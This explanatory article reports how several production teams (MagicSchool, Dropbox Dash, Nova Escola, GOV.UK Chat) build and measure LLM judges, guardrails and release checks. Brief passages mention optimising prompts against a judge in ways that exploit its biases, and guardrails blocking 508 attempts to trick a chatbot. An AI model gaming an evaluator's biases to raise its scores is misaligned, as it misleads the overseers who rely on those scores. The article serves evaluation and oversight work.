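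If all 80 answers came from the judge's own flags, the set would contain none of the errors it missed. Customer complaints and random samples are better sources. Staff can also write wrong answers deliberately, but Sinha's results with swapped answers showed that artificial errors can be much easier to catch than real ones.

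## What production teams have built and measured

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for teachers and students. Its model judges flagged so many good answers that analysts struggled to find the real failures. This seemed to be the opposite of the fault Jain and colleagues found in their judges, which passed most of the bad comments. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company changed and what happened to the errors.

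### MagicSchool's flood of false alarms

The company runs 21 evaluators, each a judge with a rubric for one kind of failure. Four check for critical failures, such as responding badly to a student in distress or getting facts wrong. The others cover tone, teaching value and the form of the output, such as whether an answer gives away the solution or breaks off halfway. The evaluators run offline, on test answers and samples of live traffic. A separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time when a student types something worrying.

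Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations flagged 140,000 failures. The team had a second model re-examine all of them, and it confirmed only 6%, or about 8,400. Some of the others may still have been real failures, since model judges often pass bad answers.

A change of judge model could also cause false alarms. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team then had to spend time establishing that the products hadn't become worse.

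### The three changes

The team began using a unanimous-fail panel, in which one model grades an answer up to five times with the same rubric, and the answer fails only if every run fails it. The program stops as soon as one run passes the answer, so most good answers need only one call. Split verdicts go into a lower-priority record that analysts can consult.

Suppose the runs are independent and a judge wrongly fails a particular good answer 20% of the time. All five runs will fail it only 0.03% of the time. If the judge has misunderstood the rubric and fails the answer 95% of the time, all five runs will still fail it 77% of the time. Requiring all five runs to agree before failing an answer therefore removes random false flags much better than it removes consistent mistakes. It also lets some bad answers through, because one that fails 90% of single runs will fail all five only 59% of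 the time.

The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgments about tone, writing and teaching, GPT-5.4 for checklist-like tasks such as verifying maths, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for one evaluator. The best model often depended on the number of runs, so the team chose the model and the number of runs together.

Finally, the team rewrote most of the rubrics so that answers fail only in clear and material cases. In ten rubrics, the team now instructs the judge to pass an answer if the violation is debatable. Under six, an answer fails only if the fault dominates it. Under eleven, the judge assesses whether the answer as a whole shows the failure, where previously any item on a list could trigger it.

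The old rubric for flattery, for example, failed any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together, including warm replies that also told the student exactly what to improve. The new one fails an answer only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching. If the judge has to search sentence by sentence to find five, the answer passes.

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but they think the rubrics helped most. For three critical evaluators, running the same rubric three times instead of once cut flags by about 40% on average. The readability evaluator went from flagging 11.28% of test cases to none with a single run, so repeated runs played no part in that improvement.

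### Two test sets

The team measured how often each evaluator flagged anything on 2,482 edge cases. A program generated the prompts to cover 12 products, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them. Earlier versions of the test included real production answers, but those answers contained too few failures to be useful.

The team also built a set of 570 deliberately severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would score perfectly on a test that measured only false alarms. Models generated most of the failures on request. Commercial models refused to write realistic failures involving self-harm or abuse, so the staff wrote those themselves with help from an older open model. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones.

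Critical evaluators had to catch all their severe cases. The team rejected one candidate rubric for student safety because it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored clear signs of distress. Among the versions that met the requirements, the team preferred the one that flagged the fewest edge cases.

| Evaluator | Runs now | Edge cases flagged, before | Edge cases flagged, after | Severe cases caught, before | Severe cases caught, after |
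|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow answers | 5 | 54.71% | 0.12% | 96.5% | 100% |
| AI-style writing | 4 | 43.71% | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| Readability | 1 | 11.28% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Student safety | 3 | 1.41% | 0.24% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematical errors | 5 | 0.32% | 0.40% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Truncated text | 1 | 0.52% | 0.56% | 100% | 100% |

Before the changes, the 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags on the edge cases, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, a precision of 48.9%. They also caught all 570 severe cases.

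Rohlfs and colleagues regard analysts' attention as the scarce resource. If an analyst needs five minutes to read each flag, finding one real failure would have taken about 14 hours before the changes and ten minutes after.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The team found more real failures with the softer rubrics, 43 instead of 24, partly because it also tightened nine evaluators against failures it considered a priority, including mathematical errors. The audits also differed. People checked all 88 new flags by hand, but fixed rules filtered out many of the 4,002 old ones, which may have included some real failures.

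Most of the confirmed failures were also simple. Thirty of the 43 were answers that broke off or were malformed. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13 were real failures, a precision of 22%. Twenty of those 58 flags came from the evaluator for incomplete answers, and they are described as false alarms in the paper's main text but as true failures in a table note. Only the main text fits the totals, because adding 20 true failures to the other 30 would exceed 43.

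The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases that it used to report the results, so new cases would probably produce more false alarms. The perfect score on severe failures is also uncertain, because each evaluator had at most 79 such cases. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 95.4% for an evaluator that caught all 79 of its cases and 73.5% for one that caught all 12.

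A more serious limitation is that nobody measured how many failures the new system misses on real traffic. The severe test cases are synthetic and obvious, but unanimity and softer rubrics are most likely to let through moderate failures, and the test sets weren't used to measure how many of those the system misses.

Five other evaluators never became good enough to deploy. They check whether an answer follows every instruction in a conversation, which can involve long prompts and many rules. The best versions flagged only 2.2% to 20.7% of the edge cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now favour a separate evaluator for each important instruction, which fits Liao and colleagues' finding that judges are less consistent when they check many rules at once.

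### Why a lenient judge can still raise too many flags

In Jain and colleagues' study, 7.5% of the comments were invalid, and about a third of the typical judge's flags were correct. If only one answer in 1,000 were bad, 0.6% of the same judge's flags would be correct, matching MagicSchool's precision before the changes. Analysts would have to sort through many false alarms, and the judge would still miss three-quarters of the bad answers.

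At MagicSchool, 21 evaluators gave roughly 52,000 verdicts on edge cases, of which 43 (0.08%) were confirmed failures. The true share may be higher, since nobody labelled the cases that passed.

The rubrics also differed in how easy they were to pass. Jain and colleagues accepted many kinds of comment as valid, including those that only explained the program, while an output could fail MagicSchool's old checklists in many ways.

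The right voting rule then depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Jain and colleagues' four-vote veto helped because misses were distorting their estimate of how good a model was. MagicSchool wants to find fixable faults in its products, and these tend to recur, so the evaluators have more than one chance to catch them. If a panel catches a fault 30% of the time, it will flag at least one of ten independent occurrences 97% of the time. A single miss therefore matters little to MagicSchool, unless the panel consistently overlooks that kind of fault.

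A live filter has only one chance to catch a bad answer, because any it misses reaches a user. Rohlfs and colleagues say their unanimity rule would be wrong for live filtering. The shop could reasonably require unanimity before asking staff to read a slightly unclear answer about returns, but let a single flag hold back advice on mixing cleaning products.

### Dropbox Dash

Dropbox's work assistant relies on judges to decide whether a change to the software can go ahead. Kulkarni and colleagues tried embedding similarity and word-overlap scores first. These caught answers that had drifted far from the subject, but an answer could score well on BERTScore and still name files that didn't exist. The team moved to judges for that reason, and it now divides its measures into three types:

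| Type | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no condition | the answer cites its sources | a failure stops the change |
| Numerical limit | source F1 of at least 0.85; 95% of answers within 5 seconds | a result outside the limit stops the change |
| Rubric score | tone, formatting, quality of the narrative | the team watches the trend |

Source F1 is the F1 score for the documents the assistant retrieves, so it measures the search, not the wording of the answer. A small set of questions runs on every proposed change, and a larger, stricter set runs before release. After release, the same judges score a sample of live traffic. Dashboards show medians over one, six and 24 hours. A sharp drop triggers an alert, and the team may restore the previous version.

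Many of the faults these tests caught came from prompt edits. Changing one word of an instruction could make citations much less accurate. The model judges' prompts need the same care, so every few weeks people label a sample of outputs and compare their labels with the judges' scores.

*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a later stage, in which the judges help to improve the assistant. People first graded a sample of internal chats and wrote down their reasons. They graded five points, including whether the assistant understood the request and chose the right documents. An optimisation program used these labels to rewrite the judges' prompts so that their scores came closer to the human ones. It then tried new prompts for the assistant on old conversations, and the judges scored the results.

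The new assistant gave 26% fewer incomplete answers and missed key parts of the request 13% less often, while using 5.4% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The gains are substantial, but Jumani and Meyerzon report neither how closely the judges agreed with people nor any separate human check of the improvement. Tuning a prompt to a judge's scores can raise them partly by exploiting the judge's biases.

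A judge's errors can spread further when a team trains other models on the judge's verdicts. According to Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, people label a small set of search results and use it to tune a large model. That model then labels hundreds of thousands of results or more, and those labels are used to train the smaller model that ranks results for users. Wang and Meyerzon (2026) warn in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* that without systematic tuning, such judges can become a main source of new faults as models change.

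### Nova Escola's lesson plans

Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit, has a WhatsApp assistant that writes lesson plans for teachers. The assistant generated 436,000 plans in 2025, according to the organisation's own slides, *International Practices in K-12 Mathematics Education*. Several educators label each plan in a test set against a rubric, and the team divides the labelled plans into separate groups for writing, tuning and testing the model judges. The team aims for each judge to catch more than 85–90% of bad plans and pass more than 85–90% of good ones.

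*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk by Lucas Machado Rocha, who led the work. The hardest part was getting people to label the plans consistently. Two annotators agreed less often than chance would predict, because the team hadn't defined clearly enough what made a plan good. The team rewrote the rubric with its education specialists and labelled the plans again.

It had also written the first rubric before looking at the assistant's mistakes, so people spent time labelling plans for faults that never occurred. The assistant sometimes gave a plan two learning goals instead of one, and changing the prompt fixed this without a judge.

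ZenML's *Implementing Production-Ready LLM Evaluations for AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2026), a software vendor's account of the same project, says the team now uses four judges after about a year of work. They check whether a plan matches the curriculum skills the teacher needs, has suitable objectives, covers its activities in enough depth and has an accurate title. The team runs them on every proposed change to the software and daily on live traffic. The curriculum judge has by far the lowest pass rate, so the team has made it their priority.

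The two accounts differ on how much traffic the judges evaluate. Husain gives 2%. ZenML says the team started at 2% and later raised the share to about 80%, because the small sample gave unstable results across so many grades and subjects. At the 2025 rate of about 1,200 plans a day, 2% is about 24 plans.

Suppose a judge only just meets the lower target, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 15%. It will flag 18.5% of plans if 5% are bad, and 22% if the share of bad plans doubles to 10%. With 24 plans a day, the standard error is about eight points, which is too large to reliably detect that 3.5-point change in one day's results. With 80% of the traffic, or roughly 960 plans, the standard error is 1.3 points and the change would probably be visible.

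Nova Escola hasn't published the error rates the four judges reached. ZenML describes them as acceptable but imperfect, and says the daily monitoring hasn't yet caught a major fault. The checks on proposed changes have been more useful so far.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot, which answers questions from official guidance on the GOV.UK website, combines embeddings, harm checks, judges and experts. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how it works. The chatbot uses embeddings to find guidance that matches the question, not to grade the answer as the shop's relevance check does.

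GOV.UK Chat, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses one guardrail to block inappropriate questions before the model answers and another to check the finished answer. According to the official record, the second guardrail uses a language model to look for unsuitable tone, poor quality and personal advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes. Offline, judges score relevance, factual accuracy and whether the guidance supports the answer. The team's public test tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, compares the output of individual parts of the system with an expected result.

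In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the larger pilot. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, partly because the underlying models improved. Many of the remaining inaccurate answers were incomplete. The accuracy figures come from both experts and automated tools, and the team hasn't published the judges' error rates, so the contribution of each layer is unknown.

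The guardrails also stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, though the count can only include attempts that the team recognised.

Checking answers before release slows them down. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster responses. Showing the first words while the model writes the rest would help, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails first.

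The project's public code contains an example of how a judge can fail unnoticed. In *Add faithfulness metric* (2025), the developer chaecramb added a judge that extracts facts from the guidance and claims from the answer, then checks each claim against the facts. The score is the share of claims that the guidance doesn't contradict, so a verdict of "don't know" counts in the answer's favour.

In one test about applying for a passport, the judge received no guidance. It returned "don't know" for every claim it checked, yet the answer got a perfect score of 1.0, with an explanation that it "fully aligns" with the guidance. Another developer later traced the problem to a bug in the judge's code. The code looked up the answer's sources in the database, but the test command never saved them there. After the fix, an answer about starting a business scored 1.0 with the guidance, the same as without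 it, so the score alone would not have revealed the bug.

The shop's judge could fail in the same way if the policy page went missing and a program counted the judge's "can't tell" verdicts as passes. Counting those verdicts separately would expose the fault. So would regularly giving the judge an answer that contradicts the page, such as "60 days", and checking that the judge rejects it.

### What stops a release and who reads the flags

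| Team | What can stop a release | What the team monitors | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicSchool | staff, after weighing evaluator results | samples of live traffic; split verdicts at low priority | analysts, some with teaching experience |
| Dropbox | missing citations; source F1 or speed outside its limit | tone, formatting and narrative; samples of live traffic | engineers and product teams |
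| Nova Escola | staff, after comparing four judges' results on each change | daily pass rates | education specialists and engineers |
| GOV.UK Chat | staff, after pilots and security tests | safety and quality flags from live use | the AI team, with content and subject experts |

Only Dropbox describes fixed limits that automatically stop a change, and its examples are mostly things a program can measure reliably. Model judges' scores for tone and style are too unstable to use this way. If MagicSchool had automatically blocked releases whenever factual accuracy fell below 90%, the vendor's upgrade would have needlessly stopped every release that day.

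In GOV.UK Chat, a guardrail can withhold a single answer without anyone's approval, but people decided whether to launch the service. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that security experts, including the AI Security Institute, tested the service before launch. None of the four teams describes using embedding similarity to block an answer or a release.

Automatic grading lets a small team grade far more answers than it could read. The delivery company DoorDash went from an average of one piece of employee feedback a day to 2,000 automatically graded sessions. Fully testing a new version used to take more than six hours by hand and now takes about 20 minutes. But someone still has to read the failures, and at MagicSchool's original precision, 100 flags a day would usually contain at most one real problem.

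The reader's knowledge limits what the team can learn from those flags. Nova Escola's education specialists can tell whether an activity suits a particular grade, which an engineer might not know. At Dropbox, an engineer can easily see that a citation is missing, but may need to ask a cited document's owner whether the document is out of date.
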